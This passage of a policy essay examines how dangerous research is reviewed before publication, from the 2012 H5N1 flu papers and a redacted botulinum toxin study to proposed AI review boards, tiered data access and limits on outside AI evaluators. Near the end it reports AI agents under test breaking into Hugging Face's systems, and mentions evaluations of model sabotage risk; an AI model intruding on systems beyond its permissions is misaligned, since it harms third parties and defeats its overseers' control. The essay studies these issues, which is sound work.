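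At the Geneva meeting the authors presented data they had not published, and they then revised their manuscripts. HHS called NSABB back on 29 and 30 March to judge the new versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the results:

| Paper | December 2011 | March 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Kawaoka's | Publish without the details | Publish in full (unanimous) |
| Fouchier's | Publish without the details | Publish the data, methods and conclusions after scientific clarifications (12 votes to 6) |

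On 20 April the director of NIH announced that he and the health secretary agreed that the H5N1 papers should be published, The Scientist reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's soon afterwards.

### Why the board changed its answer

NSABB's standard favoured publication. The board supported restricting information only if someone could directly misuse it to create a significant and near-term risk, or if the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. Apollo Research, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to make a project public.

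Most members concluded that the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term. They had also heard new evidence that the details could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. They feared that other countries would think the United States was withholding information they needed, and would cooperate less. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's paper gave enough information for near-term misuse. They also doubted that countries could use the details soon, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Both sides had read the same manuscript but disagreed about how dangerous its viruses were.

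Michael Osterholm, one of the six, offered another explanation in a letter to NIH that leaked in April. He directed the infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota that publishes the news service CIDRAP. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reported that he believed NIH officials had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, but he thought officials were more interested in getting the government out of a dilemma than in weighing risks and benefits.

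Osterholm's most serious complaint was about the experts who advised the board on how easily others could repeat the experiments. They did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so the board's decision would affect their own work. He also said that nobody from frontline surveillance had spoken, and that the classified security briefing was close to useless. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, said the letter made valid points.

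Amy Patterson, the NIH official who received the letter, rejected the charge. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports her reply that NIH had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March, that it could find no comments from Osterholm, and that he had not proposed any other experts. She said the board's own members were experts whom the government had chosen for their impartiality, and several had told her that the briefing was thorough. She added that the board had judged revised papers with new data, so it had not simply been asked to reconsider its old answer.

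Osterholm's own vote supports part of Patterson's case. He and every other member voted to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, so a slanted agenda probably doesn't explain that result. It could more plausibly have influenced the decision on Fouchier's paper, where a majority would have opposed publication if four members had switched their votes. Neither letter establishes whether different speakers would have changed those four votes.

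Nobody disputed that NIH, which had funded both studies, also organised the meeting where the board judged them. NIH had reason to want its grants to look well spent and the controversy to end. So even a board whose members have no stake in a paper can depend on an interested party for its evidence.

### Who took part and what they stood to gain

The WHO meeting had a more obvious problem, because both authors were among the 22 participants. Editors from the two journals also took part. Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official who led the meeting, said afterwards that he had invited most participants because they had a role in the research, had supplied the original viruses, or could help carry out a solution. CIDRAP's *Biosecurity panel chief voices mixed reaction to WHO meeting* (2012) quotes him as saying that the meeting was not meant to be a broad debate on research versus security.

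| Participants | Stake in the outcome | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Fouchier and Kawaoka | Credit for their own papers | Full publication |
| The journals' editors | Prominent papers for their journals | Ready to redact on conditions, then published in full |
| WHO's invited experts | Many had a part in the research or the supply of viruses | Full publication after a delay, with two dissenters |
| NIH and HHS | NIH had paid for the research, and HHS was responsible for public health | Followed NSABB both times |
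| NSABB's members | Appointed to be impartial, but NIH arranged their meetings | Redaction, then full publication by a split vote |

Leaving out the two authors would hardly have changed the balance of opinion in Geneva, where the choice of the other participants mattered more. Peter Sandman, a consultant on communicating risk, told CIDRAP that the group would lean against restrictions because it included so many scientists and because WHO wanted to protect a fragile agreement under which countries share virus samples. He thought that how safe is safe enough is a question of values, and that society should answer it rather than experts who "have a horse in the race".

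A person's stake did not always predict his position. Fauci's institute had funded the studies, but he still opposed full publication in February. Excluding everyone connected to the work would have removed one of the two dissenters, as well as the authors, whose clarifications helped persuade NSABB in March. A board can keep most of the benefit of having authors present by questioning them about their work and then deliberating without them.

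### Influence without a veto

NSABB could not block a paper. Its recommendations went to the director of NIH and the health secretary, and HHS then consulted the rest of the government, according to NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012). Even then, the government presented its view to the journals in December as a request.

The board was still influential. The editor of *Science* said the papers had been on track to appear in mid-March, so Kawaoka's came out about seven weeks late. The journals had the final say on what they printed, but they waited for the government. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that when NSABB endorsed full publication, *Nature*'s editor said his journal would go ahead "subject to any outstanding regulatory or legal issues". The researchers also had reason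 to cooperate with an agency that paid for their work.

The board's first recommendation failed mainly because nobody could carry it out. Publishing the conclusions alone made sense only if health officials and vaccine researchers could get the details privately. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, vet them, and deal with the legal restrictions. The Geneva group judged that this could not be done quickly, and in late April Patterson wrote that the government was still working on it. The remaining options were to publish everything or keep waiting. Keim was disappointed, because he thought redacted papers could have persuaded policymakers to prepare better for flu.

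The voting rule also mattered. If any single board member could have blocked publication, Fouchier's paper would have failed in March, though Kawaoka's would still have passed.

### The toxin that looked worse than it was

The next prominent case began with the authors, Stephen Arnon and Jason Barash of the California Department of Public Health. While investigating a baby's botulism, they had found what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known. It would have been the first new type in more than 40 years. Their paper, *A Novel Strain of Clostridium botulinum*, reported in October 2013 that none of the available antitoxins neutralised the toxin in the standard test on mice.

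Arnon's team in California left out the toxin's genetic sequence so that nobody could make it before an antitoxin existed. Arnon had consulted the US government, according to Medical Xpress' *US researchers withhold data in botulism study* (2013), and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its rule that authors must publish such sequences. In *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) knew of no earlier life sciences paper that had been redacted for security. David Relman, an NSABB member who had opposed full publication of the flu studies, told Scientific American that Arnon's team "did the right thing", though he hoped such cases would remain rare.

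Wasil and colleagues cite this toxin case as an example of responsible sharing, but Pandora Report's *C. botulinium’s Deadliest Toxin* summarises reporting by the broadcaster NPR that Arnon was reluctant to share information about the toxin with other scientists or federal officials.

Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and the University of Wisconsin later studied the toxin and found it less of a threat than the first papers had suggested, CIDRAP reported. The discoverers remained more worried. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2016), a group that included the discoverers, reported in *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin* that existing antitoxins neutralised the toxin, but only with at least 1,190 parts of antitoxin to one of toxin. They therefore still saw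 a need for stronger and safer antitoxins.

The original claim that no available antitoxin worked was thus too strong, though the toxin was still hard to treat. Withholding the sequence may have been overcautious, but it was not clearly so. In 2013 the authors had test results suggesting that doctors could not treat people poisoned with the toxin. Waiting for further study was reasonable because the delay mainly affected a small group of specialists, provided they could get the sequence privately.

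Withholding the toxin's sequence may have delayed a correction to the estimate of its danger, because other specialists could not compare the sequence with those of known toxins. Arnon and Barash also had different incentives from the flu researchers. They got their papers and the credit for the discovery, while withholding the sequence made it harder for rivals to follow up. There is no evidence that this was their motive, but an independent reviewer could have asked who needed the sequence and set a date for reconsidering the decision.

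### American rules from 2012 to 2026

In its March 2012 report, NSABB argued for identifying the risks of dual-use research well before a manuscript is ready. The government issued its first general policy on overseeing such work the same week. It added rules for research institutions in 2014 and guidance on possible pandemic pathogens in 2017, and replaced all three with a single policy in 2024.

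The 2024 policy applied to federally funded research on certain pathogens and toxins and to certain kinds of experiment. The scientist in charge had to check whether a project was covered. A committee at the institution then reviewed that judgment and worked with the scientist on a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency had to approve the plan. Work that might create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential also needed review at a higher level of government.

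In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a germ or toxin more harmful or easier to spread. The order also called for a strategy to govern research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

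The replacement for the 2024 policy came in July 2026. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research at all. A proposal that might fall into that category goes through several checks:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project might qualify.
2. A review committee at the institution assesses the risks and benefits together with the scientist, and they write a plan to reduce the risks.
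3. A single national review body examines the assessment and makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides.

The institution's committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise, and none may have a conflict of interest with the research under review. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents but doesn't require any outsiders. A university could therefore fill the committee with its own professors. They would be independent of the scientist but not of the university, which wants the grant. They would also write their assessment jointly with the scientist under review.

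The national body must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It is independent of the university, but the agencies that fund the research set it up, so Osterholm's complaint could arise again. Each year it may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said their work was not risky.

The government has little direct control over publication under these rules. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and the committee's review. The policy only suggests that journals consider stricter review for risky papers. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the federal office for health emergencies, says the policy is not intended to impede publishing. A funding agency can still use the risk plan, which scientists accept as a condition of the grant, to restrict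 what they share. Scientists or institutions that break the rules may lose their funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The new system was not fully in place in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that projects the agency had already flagged would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to create the national body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, though another passage gave departments until January 2027. It is unclear whether they met the earlier deadlines. A 17 November newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026) described the policy but mentioned no guidance.

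Critics worry that the rules will stop useful work. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the rules' broad categories could weaken the country's response to outbreaks. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt clear, objective criteria. Reviewers are likely to be over-cautious when definitions are vague and the penalties for missing a dangerous project are severe. The same may be true of an AI lab's internal reviewers.

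### What AI labs can and cannot borrow

Some of the problems at biology's review boards would arise at any board. An AI company that set up an outside board could sway even impartial members by choosing which experts they heard. Letting the board set its own agenda and call its own witnesses would reduce this risk. The company would also need a working system for sharing sensitive details before it asked the board to consider redaction. In the invented case of the hospital paper, it would need to know which security staff at rival labs could receive the method for removing a model's refusals.

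Other parts of the system depended on public money. NIH had funded both flu teams, and the 2026 policy relies on scientists' fear of losing federal grants. An AI company that pays for its research from sales and investment has no grant to lose. In biology, too, institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, with a warning that refusal may affect future funding and contracts. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop dangerous gain-of-function research nationwide. A similar warning might influence an AI lab that wanted government contracts, but the state would need legal powers to compel other labs.

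The flu researchers also needed a journal to accept their papers, so the government and NSABB could try to persuade editors as well as the research teams. An AI lab can publish on its own website, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, so there may be no editor to delay a paper while others assess it.

Disinterested experts are likely to be harder to find in AI than in biology. Biology had many experts in universities, public health agencies and international organisations, and NSABB could assemble 18 voting members. Even so, Osterholm objected that the specialists who advised them had a stake in the answer. In AI, much of the knowledge about the most advanced models is inside a few competing companies, and outsiders often need those companies' permission to study the models. The shortage is less severe for some subjects. DeepMind could find outside experts to consult about AlphaFold because biologists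 and biosecurity specialists already understood what someone could do with protein structures.

The most important difference is that Fouchier, Kawaoka and the two journals wanted to publish, so NSABB's task was to decide whether to slow them down. At an AI company, the authors may want to publish a warning that their employer wants to suppress. If an outside board advised the company that makes the hospital software to publish the product's failure rates, the company could decline. NSABB never faced that kind of resistance, and it could not have overcome it with only the power to make recommendations.

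## Review bodies outside the lab

A review board inside one lab has no say over what other labs publish. If several labs make the same dangerous discovery, the least cautious one decides whether it becomes public. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, is the main argument for a review body that several labs share.

### Why the least worried lab decides

Suppose five labs independently discover something that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so there is a 67 percent chance that at least one publishes. With *N* labs that each err with probability *p*, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as *N* grows.

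Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive this from a model in which each actor estimates the value of an act, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of that error, a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50 percent with four actors and 58 percent with five.

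In the model behind the unilateralist's curse, every actor wants what is best for everyone and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The group still acts too often because it acts whenever its most optimistic member decides to. Hiring more conscientious researchers would therefore not remove the curse, and the private rewards for publishing would make it worse.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine believed that secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Whether they were wrong to do so is still debatable, but one group's decision to publish was enough to reveal what four governments had chosen to keep secret.

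If the five labs instead held a majority vote and all obeyed the result, they would publish wrongly only if at least three of them erred, which has a 5.8 percent chance of happening. Better internal review would reduce this risk less. If one lab's board never made a mistake, there would still be a 59 percent chance that at least one of the other four labs published wrongly. If internal boards cut every lab's error rate to 5.8 percent, the chance that at least one lab published wrongly would still be 26 percent.

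A lab can reduce the unilateralist's curse on its own by requiring a wider margin of safety before it publishes. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a lab with one counterpart should publish only if its estimate of the value of publishing exceeds zero by about half a typical error, and a lab with three counterparts should require a full typical error. A simpler rule is for each lab to guess how a majority of the labs would vote and act on that guess. Neither method requires labs to show each other anything, but a lab has to guess who else has the result, and its restraint achieves little if the others don't follow the same rule.

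### What a vote cannot correct

The 5.8 percent figure assumes that the labs make mistakes independently. But they hire from the same universities, read the same papers and compete for the same customers, so they are likely to overlook the same dangers. Suppose the five labs sometimes share a single judgment, which is wrong 20 percent of the time, and otherwise judge independently.

| How often the labs all think alike | At least one wrongly publishes when each decides alone | A majority vote is wrong |
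|---|---|---|
| Never | 67% | 6% |
| Half the time | 44% | 13% |
| Always | 20% | 20% |

When labs share the same errors, the unilateralist's curse is weaker and voting helps less. If five labs always reach the same judgment, a vote gains nothing because there is no outlier to restrain.

Voting helps even less if a shared interest biases every lab. If commercial pressure gave each of five labs a 60 percent chance of wrongly judging a result safe, a majority would be wrong 68 percent of the time. Letting one lab decide for all five would be safer than voting. Letting each lab decide for itself would be riskier, with a 99 percent chance that at least one would publish.

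A binding vote could also suppress warnings. Suppose all five labs use the same method to stop their models from helping criminals, and each discovers a flaw in it that customers should know about. Each lab has an 80 percent chance of preferring silence because the news would hurt its reputation. At least one lab would publish 67 percent of the time if they decided separately, but a majority would vote to publish only 6 percent of the time.

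Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own argument, using the example of the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents on the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg gave to the press. Most of the officials who could have leaked the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among those officials would have kept the papers secret. One possible answer is to widen the electorate to include people the decision affects. An AI board would then give seats to people who rely on the labs' products, such as hospital administrators, as well as to the labs.

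If every lab on a shared board had a veto, a company could block a rival's paper about a weakness in the company's own product.

### Who would run an outside body

Several bodies outside the labs could do part of this work, and some already exist. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an outside organisation could eventually run their Catastrophic Risk Review Board for the whole industry. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed a board to advise developers on which outside researchers should get access to their models. AI conferences review some submissions for ethical problems. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford University reviews AI projects before releasing their grants. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety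 Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, controls access to sensitive data from a Microsoft study, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it sees | Is its decision binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risk board (proposed) | Undecided | Undecided | Labs' unpublished papers and release plans | Undecided |
| Board on access to models (proposed) | Undecided, but members would come from universities, industry and civil society | Undecided | Outsiders' requests to study a model | No, but the public would learn when a developer departed from its advice |
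| Conference ethics review | Conference organisers | The conference, though reviewers usually volunteer | Papers that authors submit | Only on whether the conference accepts the paper |
| Stanford's review | Stanford | Stanford | Grant proposals, before the research starts | It advises the funder, which releases no money until the review is complete |
| IBBIS access committee | Microsoft's account does not say | Microsoft, through an endowment | Researchers' requests for restricted data | Yes, on who gets the data |

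Of the five, only the shared risk board would examine a lab's unpublished work and advise whether to release it. It is also the least developed.

### A risk board shared by several labs

Wasil and colleagues recommend that each lab start with its own board, and leave a third-party or cross-lab version to later work. They don't say how such a board would choose its members or what power it would have. They also suggest that labs set up a separate channel for urgent findings. If one lab discovered that its model had a dangerous ability, for example, it could tell a vetted group of other labs without telling the public.

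The obvious objection is that labs would have to show unpublished work to competitors. A reviewer from a rival company who reads that a cheaper training method works can't forget it, even if she promises not to repeat it. The board could employ its own staff instead, though anyone who understands the most advanced models well enough to judge a paper may have worked for one of the labs, or hope to.

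How serious this is depends on the paper. In the invented hospital case, the lab would want to send its recipe for removing a model's refusals to rival security teams anyway. But a lab would want to keep a paper on a more efficient way of training models from its competitors. Labs would therefore be more willing to submit papers about attacks than papers that could speed up the race between them, and Wasil and colleagues mainly worry about the race.

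Computer security offers a partial model. Since 1998 the US government has encouraged companies in the same industry to set up centres where they pool information about threats. Security response teams use the colours of the Traffic Light Protocol to mark whether recipients may share information with anyone, only with people they trust, only with those who need it, or with nobody. But Wasil and colleagues report that mistrust and legal uncertainty still discourage companies from sharing.

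Competition law creates uncertainty for AI labs because it generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back from competing. Five labs that jointly decide to delay a paper might appear to be making such an agreement, particularly if the paper would have helped smaller companies catch up. Some of the labs might even want to keep those companies behind. Wasil and colleagues leave the question of how labs could cooperate legally to future research. A 2015 US law gave companies some immunity when they shared information about cybersecurity threats, but they still feared liability.

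An independent board that advised each lab separately would probably carry less legal risk than a binding vote among competitors. But it would do less to counter the unilateralist's curse, since a lab that disagreed could publish anyway. Labs that wanted the full benefit of a vote would probably need explicit legal permission to hold one.

A shared board would also delay publication. In the original example, publishing the dangerous paper leaves society worse off by 10. A majority vote among the five labs would lower the chance of that from 67 to about 6 percent, reducing the expected harm by about 6. Suppose the review takes three months, and each month of delay reduces a harmless paper's benefit of 10 by 2 percent, for a total loss of 0.6. The review would be worthwhile only if more than about one in eleven of the papers it covered were dangerous. Few research papers are dangerous, so a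 shared board should see only those that a lab's own reviewers have already flagged.

A board can restrain only the labs that join it. Even if four labs joined and their votes were always right, the fifth would still wrongly publish 20 percent of the time. Universities, start-ups and labs in other countries may also make the same discovery.

### A rehearsal with twenty researchers

In March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI hosted a dinner to find out whether review before publication could work. Guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish a hypothetical advance, along with its code, data and trained model. Examples included a system that generates realistic video and one that finds software flaws automatically.

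Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, report that participants expected other labs to make similar progress whatever the panel decided. On that view, a review can usually only delay a result by months or a few years, so the panel should ask what anyone could do with that time. A delay might be valuable if a handful of companies could use a private warning to build a defence. Several participants also doubted that a company could keep a large project quiet, and said that leaks sometimes force an organisation to decide before it is ready.

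Twenty of the researchers answered a short survey afterwards. Some thought openness was almost always best, some thought a review before publication could be useful, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. Despite these differences, they agreed that if the field restricted publication, it should use standard rules rather than let each organisation design its own. Leibowicz and colleagues call the sample unscientific, and the survey dates from years before labs were selling powerful models to the public.

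### A board that decides who may study a model

Liang and colleagues were also worried about developers setting release policies independently, but their board would deal with a narrower question. It would not review a lab's papers. It would consider requests from outside researchers who wanted to study a model, its code or its training data, in the following steps:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it most wants.
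2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages that explains the purpose of the study, the kind of access it needs and how the researcher will manage the risks.
3. At least three board members review the proposal, including one from the developer, and may question the researcher or negotiate a different kind of access.
4. The board's chairs recommend approving, rejecting or deferring the request.
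5. The developer makes the final decision.

The developer therefore helps write the advice and can then ignore it. Liang and colleagues accept that a board dominated by developers would not earn public trust, but they fear that one without developers would get little done and lose touch with reality. Their main safeguard is that outsiders would learn when a developer went against the board's recommendation.

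That safeguard would make some wrongful refusals visible. For example, a hospital's security team might ask for access to the model in the invented case to measure how easily an attacker could remove the model's safeguards. The company could still refuse, but if the board had recommended access, the hospital and its peers would know that the company had turned down a request that a group of experts found reasonable.

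The board would also decide individual requests, each about a particular researcher, model and purpose. Liang and colleagues expect general norms to emerge from these cases. Deciding case by case has an advantage over asking a committee to write rules for every future model, because reviewers can judge a specific request much more easily than an abstract danger. However, researchers can only apply for access to things they know exist, so the board would do nothing to reveal an incident report or a failed safety test that the company had never mentioned.

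### Ethics review at conferences

Conferences are outside the labs' control and already have experts and a process for reading thousands of papers. In 2021 the Partnership on AI recommended that conferences and journals consider, as part of peer review, how seriously authors had engaged with the possible consequences of their work. It also recommended a separate process for evaluating risk, which would let people who understand misuse assess the danger while technical reviewers assess the science.

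NeurIPS began ethics reviews in 2020, when it rejected four papers after ethics advisers reviewed them. It is less clear how much such reviews have changed what researchers do. Srikumar (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, called for more research into their effects, more experiments with the process and closer collaboration between conferences and journals. Collaboration matters because researchers can submit a paper to another conference after one rejects it.

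Many machine learning researchers post their papers online before any conference has reviewed them, and the Partnership on AI notes that some AI research bypasses peer review entirely. A conference that rejects a dangerous paper can deny its authors some prestige, but if the paper is already online, attackers can still read it.

Losing that prestige might not be enough to change an author's decision. The author in the earlier model weighed a total benefit of 15 against a harm of 10. If rejection removed 4 of her private gain of 5, her total benefit would be 11, which still exceeds the harm, so she would publish the paper herself. Conference review most influences people who need the conference, such as doctoral students looking for jobs, and has less influence on a large company whose announcements make news without it.

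Conference review also comes after the research is complete, and it covers only what authors submit. If a company's managers suppress a paper about their product, the reviewers will never see it.

### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review assesses projects before they begin, which avoids the problem of timing. Universities also have review boards that protect people who take part in experiments, but under US rules those boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the results. Much AI research has no human subjects, so it falls outside their remit.

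Stanford therefore made its new review a condition of funding. Researchers who want a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) submit a short statement of their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. The institute first chooses proposals on scientific merit. A panel of professors from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and political science then reads the statements of the likely winners. The panel may approve a project, ask for changes or request a conversation, and the institute releases the money only after the review is complete.

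The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for at least one further round on all of the large projects and 29 percent of the small ones, 16 projects in total, according to The Stanford Daily. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers afterwards. Fifty-eight percent of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67 percent of those asked for a further round. All respondents were willing to go through the review again.

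These are promising results for a fairly light process, and they surprised Bernstein, who had expected complaints about red tape. But they measure what researchers said about a review that controlled their funding and that their colleagues ran. People outside the review and the funding programme conducted the interviews, which should have made frank answers easier. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had not been reviewed, so the survey can't show whether the changes prevented any harm.

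By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to a submission by Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation. The risk of deliberate misuse came up in 61 percent of the institute's projects. In one case, researchers planned an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, and realised while completing the statement form that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought the tool would attract malicious users and pushed them to do more. The researchers then consulted federal officials, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the panel for help. The panel developed a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

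The panel can also tell the funder when it thinks a project's risks outweigh its benefits, but it does not decide what researchers may publish.

The review also depends on scarce experts' time. David Magnus, one of its founders, told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals was very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Another founder, Margaret Levi, said the team was looking for ways to avoid overburdening the professors on the panel. The Partnership on AI listed access to qualified reviewers among the field's unsolved problems. A board shared by several labs would at least need fewer experts than a separate board at each lab.

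An AI company doesn't need Stanford's grants, but its researchers do need computing time, which their managers allocate. A company could withhold computing time from a large project until an outside panel had reviewed it. The arrangement would depend on the company's goodwill, because the managers who made the rule could also waive it.

### Restricted data at IBBIS

Microsoft and IBBIS have gone further than most of these proposals by letting an outside body decide who may read particular research material. In late 2023 Microsoft researchers began a confidential study of how people might misuse AI protein-design tools. They found a weakness in biosecurity screening and worked on it privately for ten months with partners in industry and biosecurity. They published the study in *Science* on 2 October 2025, after the companies concerned had widely adopted a fix.

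Even then, the full methods and data could have helped an attacker. Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything public so that others could reproduce the work and build on it, while some wanted restraint. Microsoft and IBBIS settled on tiered access, with the tightest restrictions on the most hazardous material.

Researchers who want restricted material apply to IBBIS and state who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries, through sensitive technical data, to the software that Microsoft considers most critical. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it.

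IBBIS can declassify material when the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme permanently. This should make the committee more independent than annual payments would, because Microsoft can't threaten to stop paying when it dislikes a decision.

Health officials needed such a system in 2012 for the details of the two bird flu papers, but they had none. According to Microsoft, *Science* is the first leading scientific journal to formally endorse tiered access for handling an information hazard. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes tiered access to the AI tools themselves.

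There is still little evidence that the system works. The description comes from Microsoft, which gives no figures for how many researchers have applied, how many the committee has turned down or how long applicants waited. A slow review could hold up defensive research as effectively as a refusal. The promise not to disclose could also make the restrictions harder to challenge, because a scientist who concluded the data were harmless might be unable to show the public why.

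Microsoft also had less to lose from publication than many companies would, because the weakness was in screening systems that other organisations used, and the study let Microsoft report that it had helped to fix them. The company that makes the hospital software would have more reason to resist. It could give IBBIS or a similar body the recipe for removing its model's refusals, to share with security staff at hospitals and rival labs. The published paper could then include the success rates. But the company would have to admit that the recipe existed and agree to hand it over, and an access committee cannot make it do either.

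## Who controls what outside evaluators may publish

An access committee like the one at IBBIS can manage only what a company hands over. Some outside evaluators gather information themselves by testing a lab's unreleased models, reading its internal records or questioning its staff, and then write a report. Embedded evaluators do this from inside the lab. These evaluators don't work for the lab, but the lab decides whether to let them in, and its contract with them usually determines what they can tell the public.

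### Why a free evaluator may still hold back

Suppose an outside evaluator tests the invented hospital software and finds that the cheap attack succeeds 83 percent of the time. The company marks that figure as confidential but doesn't tell the evaluator what to conclude. The evaluator can then publish only that the safeguards have "significant weaknesses", which is its honest view but doesn't help a hospital decide whether to keep the product. If the evaluator complains, the company can choose a different evaluator next year.

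Tech Policy Press has warned that many evaluators risk becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess because they are small organisations. Evaluators also depend on these companies for access. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Even an evaluator that takes no money and cares only about the public has a reason to hold back. Suppose, again for illustration, that its future assessments of a lab are worth 100 to the public, and that one blunt passage in this year's report would raise the chance of the lab shutting it out by 5 percentage points. Publishing the passage would lose the public 5 on average, so the evaluator would leave it out if it was worth less than 5 to readers. If the lab had promised access for a fixed period and couldn't withdraw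 it, the evaluator could be blunt with little risk until renewal came near.

### What contracts allowed before September 2026

OpenAI described its terms for outside evaluators in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. Evaluators who tested a released model on their own could publish without permission. Results from testing before release fell under a nondisclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also had the final say on which parts of an evaluator's work went into its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Evaluators therefore had the least freedom to publish before a release, when a bad result could still have changed the company's plans.

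In June 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its summary of an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed this requirement in the summary and said it had signed a standard nondisclosure agreement. The stated reason for the approval was that OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The requirement gave staff who protect the company's reputation a veto over an outsider's account of its product, though it doesn't show that anyone changed the findings.

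In October 2025, Anthropic wrote its own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, then gave METR both the full and redacted drafts. METR also obtained other nonpublic evidence. In its published review, METR (2025) commented on both Anthropic's argument and its choice of redactions. Among people outside the company, only someone who has read both versions can tell the public whether the missing passages matter. But because Anthropic wrote the report, METR was responding to Anthropic's argument instead of starting with its own questions.

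### What OpenAI cut from an incident report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, into its offices to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the publication terms in unusual detail.

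OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could redact any other nonpublic information. The two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about each cut, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The researchers point out these restrictions, all of which OpenAI justified as protecting its intellectual property:

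- Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.
- OpenAI removed some quantitative detail where the report describes the scale of the transcripts.
- OpenAI had part of one agent's name replaced with a placeholder.

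None of these cuts seems designed to hide an embarrassing conclusion, and OpenAI let the researchers publish some embarrassing findings. But the researchers were sometimes unsure what a passage meant, and readers who see only the paraphrase can't offer a better interpretation.

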